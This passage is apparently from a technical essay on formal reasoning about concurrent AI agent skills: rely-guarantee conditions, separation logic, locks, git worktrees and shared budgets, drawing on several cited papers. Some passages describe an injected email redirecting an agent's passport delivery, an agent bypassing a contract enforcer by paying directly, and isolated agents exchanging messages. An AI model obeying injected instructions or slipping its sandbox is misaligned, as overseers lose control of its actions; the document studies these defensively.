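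This result is weaker than what actually happens, because it would also be true if both skills declined, and from a balance of 100 exactly one of them buys. To prove that, add two clauses to every rely and guarantee condition: the balance does not rise, and every change preserves the equation

b = 100 − 70 × (number of outcomes that read "bought")

A can then add to its postcondition that if it declined, the balance is below 70. This condition is stable because the balance cannot rise. If both skills had declined, the equation would give 100, which is not below 70. If both had bought, it would give −40. So exactly one skill buys, and 30 is left. But A and B can no longer run beside a skill that makes deposits.

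The table shows the same trade for one indivisible purchase that starts with 100 in the account.

| What A relies on | What A can promise | Who can run beside A |
|---|---|---|
| The balance does not change | A buys, and exactly 30 is left | Skills that only read the balance |
| The balance does not fall | A buys, and at least 30 is left | Also skills that make deposits |
| Nobody takes the balance from zero or above to below zero | A buys or declines, and the balance is not negative | Also other indivisible purchases |
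| Nothing about the balance | A buys or declines | Any skill that leaves A's outcome alone |

A weaker rely condition lets A run alongside more kinds of neighbour, but the author usually has to weaken the postcondition too. Weakening the rely condition never allows a stronger postcondition, because whatever A achieves among many kinds of neighbour, it also achieves among fewer.

A rely condition can also vary during a run. The two-step purchase tolerates payments by others before it reads the balance and after it has paid, and needs a steady balance only in between. *Compositional Reasoning for Shared-variable Concurrent Programs* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) attaches a separate condition to each point in a program and illustrates this with Peterson's algorithm, which lets only one of two processes at a time into a shared piece of code. Before process 1 raises its flag, it tolerates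 process 2 entering whenever process 2's own flag is up. Once process 1's flag is up, process 1 tolerates that entry only if a shared variable also shows that it is process 2's turn. The purchases could similarly use a reservation flag, which A raises before it reads and lowers after it pays. A could then make its stronger promise again, but the others would have to wait to pay while the flag is up.

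All these proofs depend on which steps are indivisible. Hayes and colleagues note that most rely-guarantee methods treat a whole assignment as one step, an assumption they call unrealistic. For example, v + v can be odd if another thread changes v between the two reads, though 2 × v is always even.

### Skills that rely on each other

A's proof assumes that B keeps to G₂, and B's proof assumes that A keeps to G₁. This reasoning is sound for safety, although it looks circular. If any step in a run broke a guarantee, there would be a first such step. If that step were A's, every earlier step by B would have been within G₂ and therefore within R₁, so A would have been running under the conditions its proof assumes. A's step would then have to be within G₁, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to B, so no step breaks a guarantee.

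The argument fails for progress. Here are two skills, with both flags down at the start:

A: wait until B's flag is up, then raise A's flag
B: wait until A's flag is up, then raise B's flag

A's author can correctly certify that A finishes if B raises its flag, and B's author can correctly certify that B finishes if A raises its flag. The circular argument would imply that both skills finish, but they wait for each other forever. There is no first violation, because a skill that has not yet kept a promise to do something eventually has not broken it. Two agents can get stuck this way if the writer waits for the reviewer's comments before drafting and the reviewer waits for a draft before commenting.

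Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out the general rule in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). They interpret a component's specification as a claim that if its assumption has held for the first n steps, its guarantee holds for the first n + 1. When two components' guarantees supply each other's assumptions, both guarantees hold at every step by the induction above. This induction doesn't work for a promise that something will eventually happen, because such a promise sets no step by which it must be kept. Their composition theorem therefore requires each component's assumptions to follow from the safety parts of the other specifications, so two components cannot each rely on the other's promise of progress.

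To prove progress, skill authors need either an order in which each skill waits only for earlier ones or a deadline on the waiting. If A waits at most ten minutes for B's flag before stopping and reporting a failure, A finishes regardless of what B does, but its postcondition is weaker.

### Contracts that an agent has to prove it keeps

A programmer can prove that a program keeps to G because its code determines what it can do, but an agent package's instructions don't constrain the model in this way. The checkpoint skill's instructions forbid any change to the state of git, which is a guarantee condition in plain English. The model may make the change anyway, so something outside the model has to enforce the condition.

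*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to do so. The parties write a contract with clauses that must be true at every moment. Each tool has a model, a relation that lists the states that may occur while the tool runs, including intermediate states and changes that outsiders may make. To call a tool, the agent must supply a formal proof that, from every state consistent with what the agent can see, every state in the tool's model satisfies the clauses. A program called the Airlock formulates the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the consulate. If an email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the call does not run.

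The state may change while the agent prepares a proof, so the proof must stay valid for a stated number of the Airlock's own intervening steps, in which it waits, makes corrections or closes the contract. The Airlock refuses a request if another of the agent's tool calls has run since the agent last viewed the state. Suppose one agent runs both purchase skills under a budget of 100, and both skills prepare proofs from a view in which nothing has been spent. Once the first payment has run, the Airlock refuses the second request because its proof rests on an outdated view. No proof exists from a fresh view either, since 70 + 70 is more than 100. The result is the same as with the indivisible purchase. Progress is less secure, because a new request replaces any pending request, so two skills that keep submitting requests could keep displacing each other.

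#### Modules and the idle model

Ciliberto and colleagues package tool models in capability modules so that they don't have to be rewritten for every contract. A payment module describes the relevant part of the world, such as the instructions the provider has received. It also describes the record that the Airlock keeps of them, defines how that record corresponds to the world, and supplies the payment tools. Every module also includes a tool called idle, which only waits. The model of idle describes what may change while none of the module's other tools is running, and it serves as the module's rely condition. In the payment module, the register of instructions stays the same, although merchants may still make charges under earlier instructions. In a mailbox module, messages may arrive and disappear, but those the module has not yet processed must remain available.

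When a contract uses a payment module and a booking module, a payment becomes a pair of tools that run together, pay on one side and idle on the other. Write E for everything that can happen to the world and the records while a tool runs, and U ⊗ V for tools U and V from two modules running together. The compatibility condition is:

E(U ⊗ V) implies E(U) on the first module and E(V) on the second

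Whatever the pair does must split into something U could have done alone and something V could have done alone. Two local properties then carry over to the combination. Each tool's model covers every state that can occur, and the records still describe the world correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this for any number of modules.

The condition can fail even if the modules share no records. Suppose the booking service takes a deposit from the same account by a route that the payment register does not cover. A booking call then causes a charge that the payment module's idle tool could not have allowed, and neither module's proof covers the two modules together.

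An author can check Jones's side conditions by comparing two written formulas, without knowing how either skill works. The compatibility condition concerns actual effects, so someone has to argue for it case by case, with knowledge of the services behind the tools. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that this part depends on the combination. The approach is less modular than Jones's, but it does not assume that a hotel's booking system comes with a guarantee condition.

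Stability matters for the records too. A travel contract might add a list that links each booking to its payment. An entry that means "the hotel issued a confirmation" stays true after a later cancellation, but one that means "the room is still held" becomes false, even though the list hasn't changed.

#### What goes wrong without isolation

The guarantees also depend on the agent having no other way to act. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that can reach the world directly, for example because it also knows the card number. While the Airlock is running a permitted tool, the agent makes a payment of its own that exceeds the budget. There are several possibilities:

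- The register does not change, and so no longer describes the account.
- The register shows the overspending, but the tool's model left that possibility out, so the proof covered too little.
- The model included the possibility, in which case the agent could never have proved the call safe.
- The contract accepts a register within budget as a true description of an overspent account, so its clauses don't protect the money.

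The models could include everything that any agent might do, but if that always includes a breach, no call has a valid proof, so the agent does no harm but also gets no work done.

The paper enforces the rely condition by restricting what the agent can reach. The agent runs in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network connection except to its model provider if the contract permits one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under this isolation, anything that can happen while a tool runs with the agent present could also happen without the agent. Engineers therefore have to justify the tool models only once, and the result holds for every agent, including a hostile one.

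Isolation restricts only the agent inside, so a second skill that runs elsewhere with its own copy of the card number is part of the environment. Either the models must allow for that skill's payments, or the Airlock must hold the only credentials that the bank accepts.

#### What the proofs cover

The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a small program can check. Ciliberto and colleagues have also formalised their general theory in Lean. They describe that work in one paragraph and refer readers to a code repository for the definitions, the checked proofs and their assumptions, but they don't list the theorems covered. A Lean proof can establish that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a payment provider respects its spending limits or that the clauses capture what the family wanted.

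The theory covers one acting agent, and the Airlock runs its calls one at a time. Two tools can overlap only if someone has built a combined tool and shown that their effects are compatible. Ciliberto and colleagues defer the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, and they leave open how often agents will find the proofs they need in time. Like the induction above, their guarantees concern safety, except for a deadline in the clauses by which the Airlock must at least have started either to pay out or to close the contract.

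### Operating-system components verified one by one

Operating-system researchers face the same problem with components whose code they know in full. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), have proved its code correct. Their proof doesn't cover the programs on top of the kernel, which run at the same time and share memory. Zhao, in *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad* (2026), observes that existing tools verify these components in isolation, so the guarantees don't cover interactions between them.

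Zhao used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to compose three concurrent components. A producer takes numbers from its private queue and puts them in a shared mailbox. A filter removes each number and passes it to a second mailbox only if it is not negative. A consumer copies the numbers from the second mailbox into a private log. Each mailbox has a flag that is up when the mailbox is full. In the first mailbox, the producer writes a number and raises the flag only when the flag is down, and the filter only lowers the flag. For that mailbox, each component's rely condition is exactly the other's guarantee condition.

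Three components need six implications, and Zhao proved each one. The main result is that the log never contains a negative number. All three components run forever, so no postcondition ever applies, and the useful results have to be stated in an invariant, a statement that every step preserves. As with the purchases, this is a safety result, so a pipeline that never moved any numbers would also satisfy it.

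The general framework took about 4,940 lines of proof and the example another 1,360. That is a lot for three components with a few lines of logic each, all designed by one person to fit together. Zhao also treats each component's test and update as one indivisible step, and leaves finer steps to future work. Plain rely and guarantee conditions describe the whole state, so each component's conditions must mention memory it never uses, and adding a component means changing every existing specification. Zhao avoids much of this with a logic that combines rely-guarantee reasoning with ownership.

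### Can anyone write the rely condition of an open environment?

Zhao's components have known neighbours, and the memory each can reach is fixed before the system starts. But a shared inbox or a public website is open to people and programs that the skill's author doesn't know about, and a critic could fairly object that nobody can list what they will do.

The objection isn't decisive, because R only has to include every change that others can make, even if many of them never happen. An author can always make R weak enough to do this, but it is difficult to then promise anything useful. Ciliberto and colleagues' classification of outside changes helps with this, and the table adapts it.

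| What outsiders can do | Example | What a skill can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because one party controls all access | A register of payment instructions | The record as it stands |
| Only add to it | A log of replies from a service | Facts about the past |
| Change it within an agreed limit | Withdrawals by other account holders | The balance minus the limit |
| Change it at a limited rate | Charges for a metered service | The present value, with a margin that grows with time |
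| Change it only after a stated time | A temporary hotel reservation | The reservation until it expires |
| Change it in any way | A flight that the airline may cancel | Nothing, so the skill needs an acceptable next step for each outcome |

The third row is easy to get wrong because, as Wickerson points out, a rely condition omits the order of other people's changes, who makes them and how many times. The condition "no withdrawal exceeds 20" therefore allows a hundred withdrawals of 20. Limiting the total requires adding a counter, w, to the state for the other holders' remaining allowance. The rely condition then requires that w stays at or above zero and b − w does not fall. If a two-step purchase finds that b − w is at least 70, the balance will still be at least 70 when it pays, however long it takes.

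If everything else running at the same time is a known program, software can derive the rely condition. Zhang and colleagues' 2016 method automatically infers what the other programs may do at each point. It requires their code, so it doesn't help with people or with a skill whose next action a language model chooses at run time.

The objection still holds where a skill needs a strong condition that nobody enforces. "No one edits this file while I work" is a usable rely condition on a drive that locks files, but without locking nothing ensures it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties deal with each such assumption by proving it, making a named party responsible for it, reducing the risk (for example, through monitoring), or accepting the risk. When a run goes wrong, this record shows which promise to examine first and who made it, though it doesn't make the assumption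 true.

In an open environment, a skill's most dependable promises are about its own steps. For example, the indivisible purchase never takes a non-negative balance below zero, even if other people empty the account a moment later. This promise requires no rely condition about the balance, only that the bank perform the check and the payment as one step.

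## Dividing state so that each skill owns its part: separation logic

As in Zhao's pipeline, a rely condition has to describe state that the skill never touches. Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, illustrate this with parallel quicksort, which divides an array into small and large values, then sorts both parts at the same time. The two sorting routines use different elements, so they can't interfere with each other, but a rely-guarantee proof still has to state that each routine changes nothing outside its own part and that others change nothing inside it. In separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, a certificate describes only the state that the skill uses, and one general rule covers the rest.

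### The separating conjunction and the frame rule

The logic has a special form of "and", the separating conjunction, written \*. A state satisfies P \* Q if we can split it into two parts with nothing in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. The notation x ↦ 4 describes a part that consists of a single cell, x, which holds 4. So x ↦ 4 \* y ↦ 4 describes two different cells, whereas the ordinary "and" would allow x and y to be two names for the same cell.

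This matters whenever one thing can have two names. Suppose latest.txt is a link to october.txt, and a skill replaces the draft in october.txt with a final version. An author who knows only that latest.txt and october.txt each hold a draft might wrongly conclude that latest.txt still holds a draft afterwards. If the precondition joins those two facts with \* instead of "and", it is false when both names lead to the same file, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

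A triple {P} skill {Q} also promises more than it did in Hoare's logic. If the skill starts in a state that satisfies P, it never reads or writes anything outside that state, except for things it creates itself. The basic rules enforce this, because a step that writes to a cell must have that cell in its precondition. The frame rule follows:

If {P} skill {Q}, then {P \* R} skill {Q \* R}

R, the frame, can be any statement about a separate piece of state. The skill runs without error when that piece is missing, so it can't be using the piece when it is present, and R is still true at the end. A certificate proved for one folder therefore holds in any file system that contains the folder.

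Software can often find the frame by taking a description of the state at some point in a program and computing the part that the next routine's precondition does not cover. Le (2025) notes in *Compositional Verification in Concurrent Separation Logic with Permissions Regions* that engineers at Meta used this technique in a tool called Infer, which caught thousands of bugs in the company's code. Infer summarises each routine once, so its work grows with the number of routines, not the number of places that call them.

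### Two owners running in parallel

O'Hearn's rule for parallel composition uses the same idea. If {P₁} A {Q₁} and {P₂} B {Q₂}, then:

{P₁ \* P₂} A and B in parallel {Q₁ \* Q₂}

Each skill owns its part of the state, meaning that only that skill may read or write it. For quicksort, the proof consists of the certificates for the two sorting routines and the observation that the two parts of the array don't overlap. In their 2016 retrospective *Concurrent Separation Logic*, Brookes and O'Hearn point out that the rule is unsound with an ordinary "and", because one process could change shared state in a way that invalidates what the other's proof assumes about it.

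The rule needs one certificate per skill and one division of the state among the skills, with no pairwise checks. Someone still has to find that division, and it may not exist. In the two purchases from one account, each skill needs the balance in its precondition, and no state satisfies balance ↦ 100 \* balance ↦ 100. The rule then yields a triple that is valid but applies to no state, because its precondition is never true.

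Ownership also settles the earlier case of the skill that tidies a desk and certifies that a shut window stays shut. The frame rule lets the skill's author prove this only if the window is in the skill's part of the state. If another skill owns the window, the proof cannot include it, so the author has to drop the guarantee.

### State behind a lock

So far the rule covers only skills that never interact. For state that several skills must use, O'Hearn adapted an idea from Hoare's work of 1972. Each lock has a resource invariant, a statement about the piece of state that it protects. A skill that takes the lock becomes the owner of that piece and may assume the invariant. It can break the invariant while it holds the lock, but must restore it before release. With I for the invariant, the proof rule is:

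If {P \* I} steps {Q \* I}, then {P} take the lock, do the steps, release it {Q}

For the purchases, the invariant I can be "the balance is not negative". Each skill takes the lock, reads the balance, pays if there is enough, records whether it bought, and releases the lock. P and Q mention only the skill's private record of the outcome. As with the bank's indivisible operation, each skill is guaranteed to buy or decline without overdrawing the account. After releasing the lock, a skill can rely only on the balance not having been negative when the lock was last free.

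Ownership can also move from one skill to another. In Brookes and O'Hearn's main example, one process creates a record in memory and puts its address in a buffer. Another takes the address out, uses the record and deletes it. The buffer's invariant is that the buffer owns the record when full and nothing when empty. Putting the address in the buffer therefore ends the sender's ownership, even though the sender still has the address. Both processes touch the record outside any lock, so comparing their footprints over their whole runs would show a conflict, but the proof still succeeds.

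The same pattern fits an agent that writes a draft, puts its path in a queue and leaves a reviewing agent to edit the file. The writing agent still has the path and the text in its context, so it could make another correction, and the proof would then no longer apply.

This flexibility made it hard to prove the logic correct. O'Hearn worked on the problem for several months and then asked Stephen Brookes, who solved it by requiring every invariant to be precise. A precise invariant picks out at most one part of any state, so it is clear which part changes hands. "The lock owns some of the files in this folder" is not precise because it doesn't determine which files. Reynolds had found that without this condition, the logic combined with one of Hoare's standard rules could prove false results.

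### Shares for many readers or one writer

Exclusive ownership is too strict for state that skills only read. John Boyland's remedy was to divide the permission to use a cell into fractions, and Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues (2005), in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic*, brought his idea into separation logic. A skill with the full share, 1, may read and write the cell. A skill with a smaller share may only read it. Shares can be split and recombined:

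x ↦ 4 with share 1 = (x ↦ 4 with share ½) \* (x ↦ 4 with share ½)

While anyone holds a fraction, nobody else can hold 1, so the value can't change. Three readers might hold a third each, and a writer has to collect all three shares. If an agent crashes while holding a share and no one recovers the share, no proof can permit another write to the cell. This is the kind of progress failure described earlier, and safety still holds.

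With fractions and locks, an author still uses the auxiliary variables of Owicki and Gries, but no longer has to check each skill's proof against the other skill's steps. In the shared counter example, doneA and doneB record which skills have added their 1. The lock can own the counter and half of each record, with the invariant "counter = doneA + doneB". A and B each keep the other half of their own record. A can rely on doneA even when it doesn't hold the lock, because no other skill can get both halves, which are needed to change it. When A takes the lock, it has both halves and can set doneA to 1. At the end, A knows from its half that doneA = 1, and B knows from its half that doneB = 1, so by the invariant the counter is 2.

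Le describes a drawback of splitting permissions. With half shares, x ↦ 4 \* y ↦ 4 no longer implies that x and y are different, because two halves of the same cell satisfy it. A proof that splits permissions among several threads can therefore lose the fact that two structures were separate, and may need that fact when the threads join. Le's system labels each piece of memory and records which labels are disjoint, so the proof can recover the separation. Le tested it on ten small but difficult concurrent programs.

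### A function renamed while another agent calls it

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for concurrency control in multi-agent systems, gives a coding example. Agent A reads utils.py, a file of helper functions, and starts to write main.py, which will import and call its function f_A. While A's model is working, agent B tidies utils.py and renames f_A to func_A. Each agent completes its own task correctly, but main.py now imports a function that doesn't exist.

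To prove that the call works, A's author needs "utils.py defines f_A" to be true at both the start and the end, which requires at least a fractional share of utils.py. B needs the full share because it writes the file. The two shares add up to more than 1, so no starting state satisfies both preconditions.

A's author could leave utils.py out of the certificate and claim only that main.py contains a call to f_A. The parallel rule then applies, and its conclusion, that main.py calls f_A and utils.py defines func_A, accurately describes the broken program.

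A finer division doesn't help either, because in this case both agents need the same function. Yang and colleagues note that locks on single functions would let two agents work on different functions in one file, where a lock on the file would make one of them wait. The table compares three ways to handle this.

| Repair | What B may do while A works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A holds a read-only share of utils.py | Read the file, but not change it | B renames the function after A returns its share, and doesn't update main.py |
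| A lock on utils.py with the invariant "f_A exists" | Change anything, if f_A exists when B releases the lock | f_A still exists but takes different arguments or returns something else |
| A and B run in sequence | Nothing | B runs second and doesn't look for callers |

The read-only share protects A's certificate only until A finishes. After that, B can take the full share, and the program is safe only if B also takes main.py and changes the call there. Running A before B has the same problem. If B runs first, A reads the new name and nobody has to search for callers, so that order is better when there is a choice.

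The lock is the only one of the three repairs that lets both agents change their files during the same period. B can't prove the plain rename correct, because f_A would be missing when B releases the lock, but it can add func_A and keep f_A as a second name for the same function. Human maintainers often do this when they retire an old name. A needs the lock briefly to read the file and again to run its tests. But the invariant has to cover what A uses, usually the function's arguments and results as well as its name.

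Yang and colleagues warn that if an agent holds a lock while its model reasons, it stops all the other agents, possibly for minutes. Agents can instead proceed and check for conflicts afterwards, but a conflict then throws away that reasoning.

### Directories, worktrees and sandboxes

Engineers who run several agents rarely write proofs, but they do assign ownership. The simplest method is to tell each agent which directories or files are its own. A stronger method is to give each agent a git worktree, which is a working copy of the whole repository in a separate folder. A sandbox goes further and restricts what the agent can access.

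*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) measured the difference between what an instruction achieves and what a worktree achieves. In its system, CAID, a manager agent works out the dependencies between parts of a job and assigns a part to an engineer agent only when the parts it depends on are complete. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs tests there and commits its changes. The manager merges the commit into the main branch. If the merge fails, the engineer who caused the conflict pulls the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again. The manager also tells engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as package initialisation files.

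Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. That team also had a manager, which assigned the engineers files that didn't overlap and warned them not to interfere with one another. All three setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmarks were PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers and uses a language model as judge, and Commit0-Lite, which asks them to write 16 Python libraries that must pass existing tests.

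| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents in one workspace, with instructions | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents in separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On the papers, the shared team did worse than one agent, while the isolated team did better. Geng and Neubig's explanation is that Commit0 starts with a file structure the manager can divide, but for a paper the manager has to invent one. That fits separation logic, where a parallel proof depends on how well the state is divided.

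The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Geng and Neubig report significance tests for CAID against the single agent (p = 0.046 on the papers and 0.006 on the libraries), but none for worktrees against the shared workspace. The single agent also beat CAID on 7 of the 20 papers. Two CAID runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, because the manager in the weaker run never assigned a file that many other files needed.

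Isolation also made the work slower and more expensive. On the papers, CAID cost about twice as much in model use as the single agent on average and took 15% longer. On the libraries, it cost more than four times as much and took more than twice as long. Geng and Neubig attribute the overhead to extra communication, merges and test runs, and give no separate figure for merging. Merges happen one at a time, so they limit how much a larger team can gain.

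On a library called simpy, four engineers with separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager gave several engineers different functions in the same file, events.py, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%, below the 77.9% that a single agent achieved. Brookes and O'Hearn describe a case where such a division does work, which Philippa Gardner named the "fiction of separation". Processes can own separate parts of an abstract object, such as individual entries in a set, even though one tangled data structure stores them all. But someone must first prove that the object's operations keep the parts separate, and engineers who merge whole versions of a file have no such operations.

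#### What a merge does not check

A worktree gives an agent its own copy of the files rather than ownership of some of them, so two agents can still change the same file or depend on each other's files. Separation logic would treat the copies as separate pieces of state and the merge as another program that needs its own certificate. Git's merge has a weak certificate because it only combines changes to text.

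In the renamed-function example with worktrees, A's tests pass in its copy, where f_A still exists, and B's tests pass in its own copy. The agents changed different files, so git merges their changes without a conflict, leaving a broken import on the main branch. CAID's engineers run tests before they submit, but under its instructions for the Commit0 tasks, the manager need not run tests itself. The import would then stay broken until someone tested the combined code.

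Stricter checks take more time. In a trial on eight libraries, Geng and Neubig had the manager review each engineer's work before merging. The team passed 60.2% of the tests, compared with 55.1% when engineers only checked their own work. The average run time rose from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds. Running the tests on the merged code before accepting the merge would be a narrower check for this fault.

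### Private state and shared state in one proof

Resource invariants describe the shared state at moments when the lock is free. They don't describe how it may change, so "the balance never falls" is hard to express. Rely and guarantee conditions describe changes easily, but they have to cover the whole state. Vafeiadis and Parkinson combined the two in a logic called RGSep. Each skill has private state, which it owns, and there is one shared state that all skills can reach. In a parallel composition, the separating conjunction divides the private state and leaves the shared state whole:

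P₁ \* P₂ holds of private state l and shared state s if l splits into separate parts l₁ and l₂, with P₁ true of l₁ and s, and P₂ true of l₂ and s

Statements about private state need no stability check, because no other skill can access it. Statements about shared state must be stable under the rely condition, as in Jones's method. The rule for running skills in parallel becomes the ordinary rely-guarantee rule when all state is shared, and O'Hearn's rule for separate owners when all state is private.

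Rely and guarantee conditions in RGSep are sets of actions. An action replaces one part of the shared state with another and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, taking a lock changes the lock bit from 0 to 1 and removes the protected list from the shared state, making the list private to the skill that took the lock. Releasing the lock reverses this. The frame rule needs an extra condition because a frame can mention shared state. If the skill changes shared state, the frame must be stable under the skill's own actions as well as other skills' actions.

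Vafeiadis and Parkinson used the logic to verify a sorted list that several threads can search and change at once. Each element has its own lock, and a thread moving along the list keeps each element locked until it has locked the next. Only four actions can change the shared state (lock, unlock, add and delete), and the proof shows that the statement "there is a sorted list here" is stable under all of them. Once a thread has unlinked an element, it owns that element privately and can dispose of it without considering other threads.

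Agents with worktrees fit this division well. Each worktree is private, the main branch is shared, and agents change it only by merging. A project could adopt the rule that no merge may remove a function name that the main branch already defines. The rule relates the state before a merge to the state after it, so it can serve as every agent's rely and guarantee condition. A could then call any function it had seen in the main branch, without anyone listing f_A in an invariant beforehand. B's plain rename would break the rule, but B could add func_A and keep the old name.

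### Frames for certificates with probabilities

A learned policy is certified to succeed only with some probability, and we can't always multiply two such probabilities, even when the policies share no state. Suppose two robots work in separate buildings and each succeeds with probability 0.7. If their failures are independent, both succeed with probability 0.49. If a single network outage can stop both, we can conclude only that both succeed with probability at least 0.4.

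Gilles Barthe, Justin Hsu and Kevin Liao published a separation logic in 2020 in which P \* Q means that the two parts are statistically independent. Its frame rule still requires that the skill not change anything the frame mentions, but this is not enough to preserve independence. Suppose y and z hold the result of the same coin toss, the frame mentions z, and a skill copies y to x. The skill never reads or changes z, but x and z are now always equal, so x is not independent of the frame. The rule therefore also requires that the precondition on the skill's side of the \* cover everything the skill reads. In the coin example, no such precondition is true, because y and z were not independent at the start. The postcondition may mention only variables that the precondition covers or that the skill writes.

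A certificate like that of Neary and colleagues gives a bound that holds from every entry state, so two robots can each meet the bound even if their starting positions are related. But a list of the objects that each robot touches can't establish that the chance events during their runs are independent, so that needs a separate argument.

### State that resists division, and isolation that leaks

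Some state has no useful parts. Half of a robot's wheels can't drive to the charger, and a flight has one departure time. A lock can protect such state, but then the skills use it in turns, which gives up the benefit of running together. (A sum of money is easier, because two skills can each receive part of it.)

Other state is easy to divide, but the property people care about spans the parts. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that writes a client program from the addresses in a configuration file while an infrastructure agent changes those addresses. Each agent can own its file and keep it correct, but "the client uses the addresses in the configuration" depends on both files. Proving that this stays true requires putting both files behind one lock or giving one agent partial ownership of the other's file. A codebase has many such properties, and "everything compiles" involves nearly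 every file, so protecting them all with locks could mean one lock on the whole repository.

Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to data structures whose copies can diverge and later converge without conflict. The copies will eventually agree, but the state they agree on may break a rule involving several of them.

Every proof in this section also assumes that a skill touches only what it owns. For an ordinary program, the proof establishes this by showing that each step has permission for the cells it uses. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the assumption depends on the directory rules, worktree or sandbox around it. These often cover less than people suppose. Two agents in separate worktrees may still use the same test database, network port or package cache. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one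 another had exchanged messages. The proof can't reveal such a failure, because it contains no statement about the channel the agents used. Engineers who know that a channel exists can treat it as shared state and write rely and guarantee conditions for it.

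## Budgets, time and other things that skills use up

Developers often give each skill its own limit, such as "spend at most 100", and test that the skill keeps to it. If two such skills draw on one account of 100, both can stay within their limits while trying to spend 200 between them. The same happens with tokens, requests per minute, battery charge and processor time. Each skill's limit covers only its own steps, so it holds whatever the other skills do. But the account's owner needs a limit on total spending, and the separate tests don't check the total.

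### Shares that add up to the total

A limit on the sum follows if each skill has a share and the shares fit within the total. Write a₁ and a₂ for what two skills use, b₁ and b₂ for their shares, and B for the total:

a₁ ≤ b₁, a₂ ≤ b₂ and b₁ + b₂ ≤ B together imply a₁ + a₂ ≤ B

Ciliberto and colleagues use this argument for a contract that pays through two payment providers under one budget. Here a₁ is the amount the first provider has charged, and b₁ is a bound on that amount, taken from the Airlock's records. The proof for each provider doesn't refer to the other. Only the inequality b₁ + b₂ ≤ B involves both, and the Airlock can check it by adding up its records. A third provider adds one term to the sum and requires no new pairwise checks.

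Shares can change during a run, but their sum must never exceed B, and no share may fall below what its holder has already used. To move 10 from one holder to another, a program therefore has to lower the first holder's share before it raises the second's. Shares must also not be negative. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for structured exchanges between language-model agents, in which an agent that delegates work gives part of its own budget to a child agent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 could give a child −50 and be left with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

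Some consumption belongs to no skill. A robot's sensors and computer drain the battery even when every skill is waiting, so two skills with half the charge each can still leave it flat too early. Stopping can also cost money. In an example by Ciliberto and colleagues, a company lets an agent run cloud jobs within a budget, and the jobs go on charging while they shut down. If b is the bill so far, r the highest combined rate at which the jobs can charge, and h the time a shutdown may take, the contract requires:

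b + r × h ≤ B

Suppose the budget is 100 and a skill's jobs cost 2 a minute and take up to five minutes to stop. The skill must start shutting them down before the bill passes 90. Now suppose a second skill runs similar jobs on the same bill, and each skill reserves only enough money to stop its own. Both start shutting down at 90, and the bill can reach 110. The reserve has to cover both skills' jobs, so it must be 20.

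### A fixed split or a common pool

Suppose two skills share a budget of 100, and each independently needs either 20 or 70, with equal probability. Each skill could get a fixed 50, or both could draw on a common pool, where each reserves what it needs before spending anything. A reservation succeeds only if the pool can still cover it.

| A needs | B needs | Fixed split of 50 each | Reservation from a pool of 100 |
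|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Serves both | Serves both |
| 20 | 70 | Serves A only | Serves both |
| 70 | 20 | Serves B only | Serves both |
| 70 | 70 | Serves neither | Serves whichever reserves first |

The four rows are equally likely, so the even split gives both skills enough in 1 case in 4, and the pool does so in 3 cases in 4. No method can do better than the pool here, because in the last row the skills need 140 in total and the budget is 100. A fixed split of 70 for A and 30 for B gives both enough whenever B needs 20, which is half the time, and no other fixed split does better.

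The advantage of a split is that A's share doesn't depend on how much B requests. If B sometimes requested 90 from a shared pool, it could leave too little for A to reserve its 20. A mixed arrangement avoids this by setting aside 20 for each skill and pooling the other 60. It still serves both skills in three cases out of four, and a skill that needs 20 always gets it.

Software can also nest limits. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for language-model agents, whatever a process uses counts against its own limit and the limit of every process above it in the chain of delegation. Three child processes could then each have a limit of 50 under a parent with a limit of 100, and together they still could not use more than 100.

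The choice matters more for a rate limit, because unused requests cannot be saved for later. If a service accepts 60 requests a minute and two skills are allotted 30 each, half the allowance goes unused whenever one skill is idle for a minute.

### Reserving before spending

A reservation protects the total only if the test and the deduction happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two skills can both test the pool before either deducts, as in the two purchases from one account. Khan (2026) reproduced this race in *Token Budgets*, a separate project from S-Bus, using three agents that each make one call to a language model under a shared cap. The program estimated each call at 31 thousandths of a US cent, and each call actually cost 23 thousandths. Each row of the table summarises 30 trials.

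| How the program shares the budget | Cap | Agents that made their call | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks the balance, makes the call, then records the cost | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Each agent reserves 31 under a lock before the call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Each agent receives a third of the budget | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent receives a third of the budget | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first method went over the cap in all 30 trials, and the others never did. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so the trials were close to identical. They demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice. Khan also wrote the faulty program for the test. It overspends only when three calls cost more than the cap, so a developer who tests with a high cap won't see the fault.

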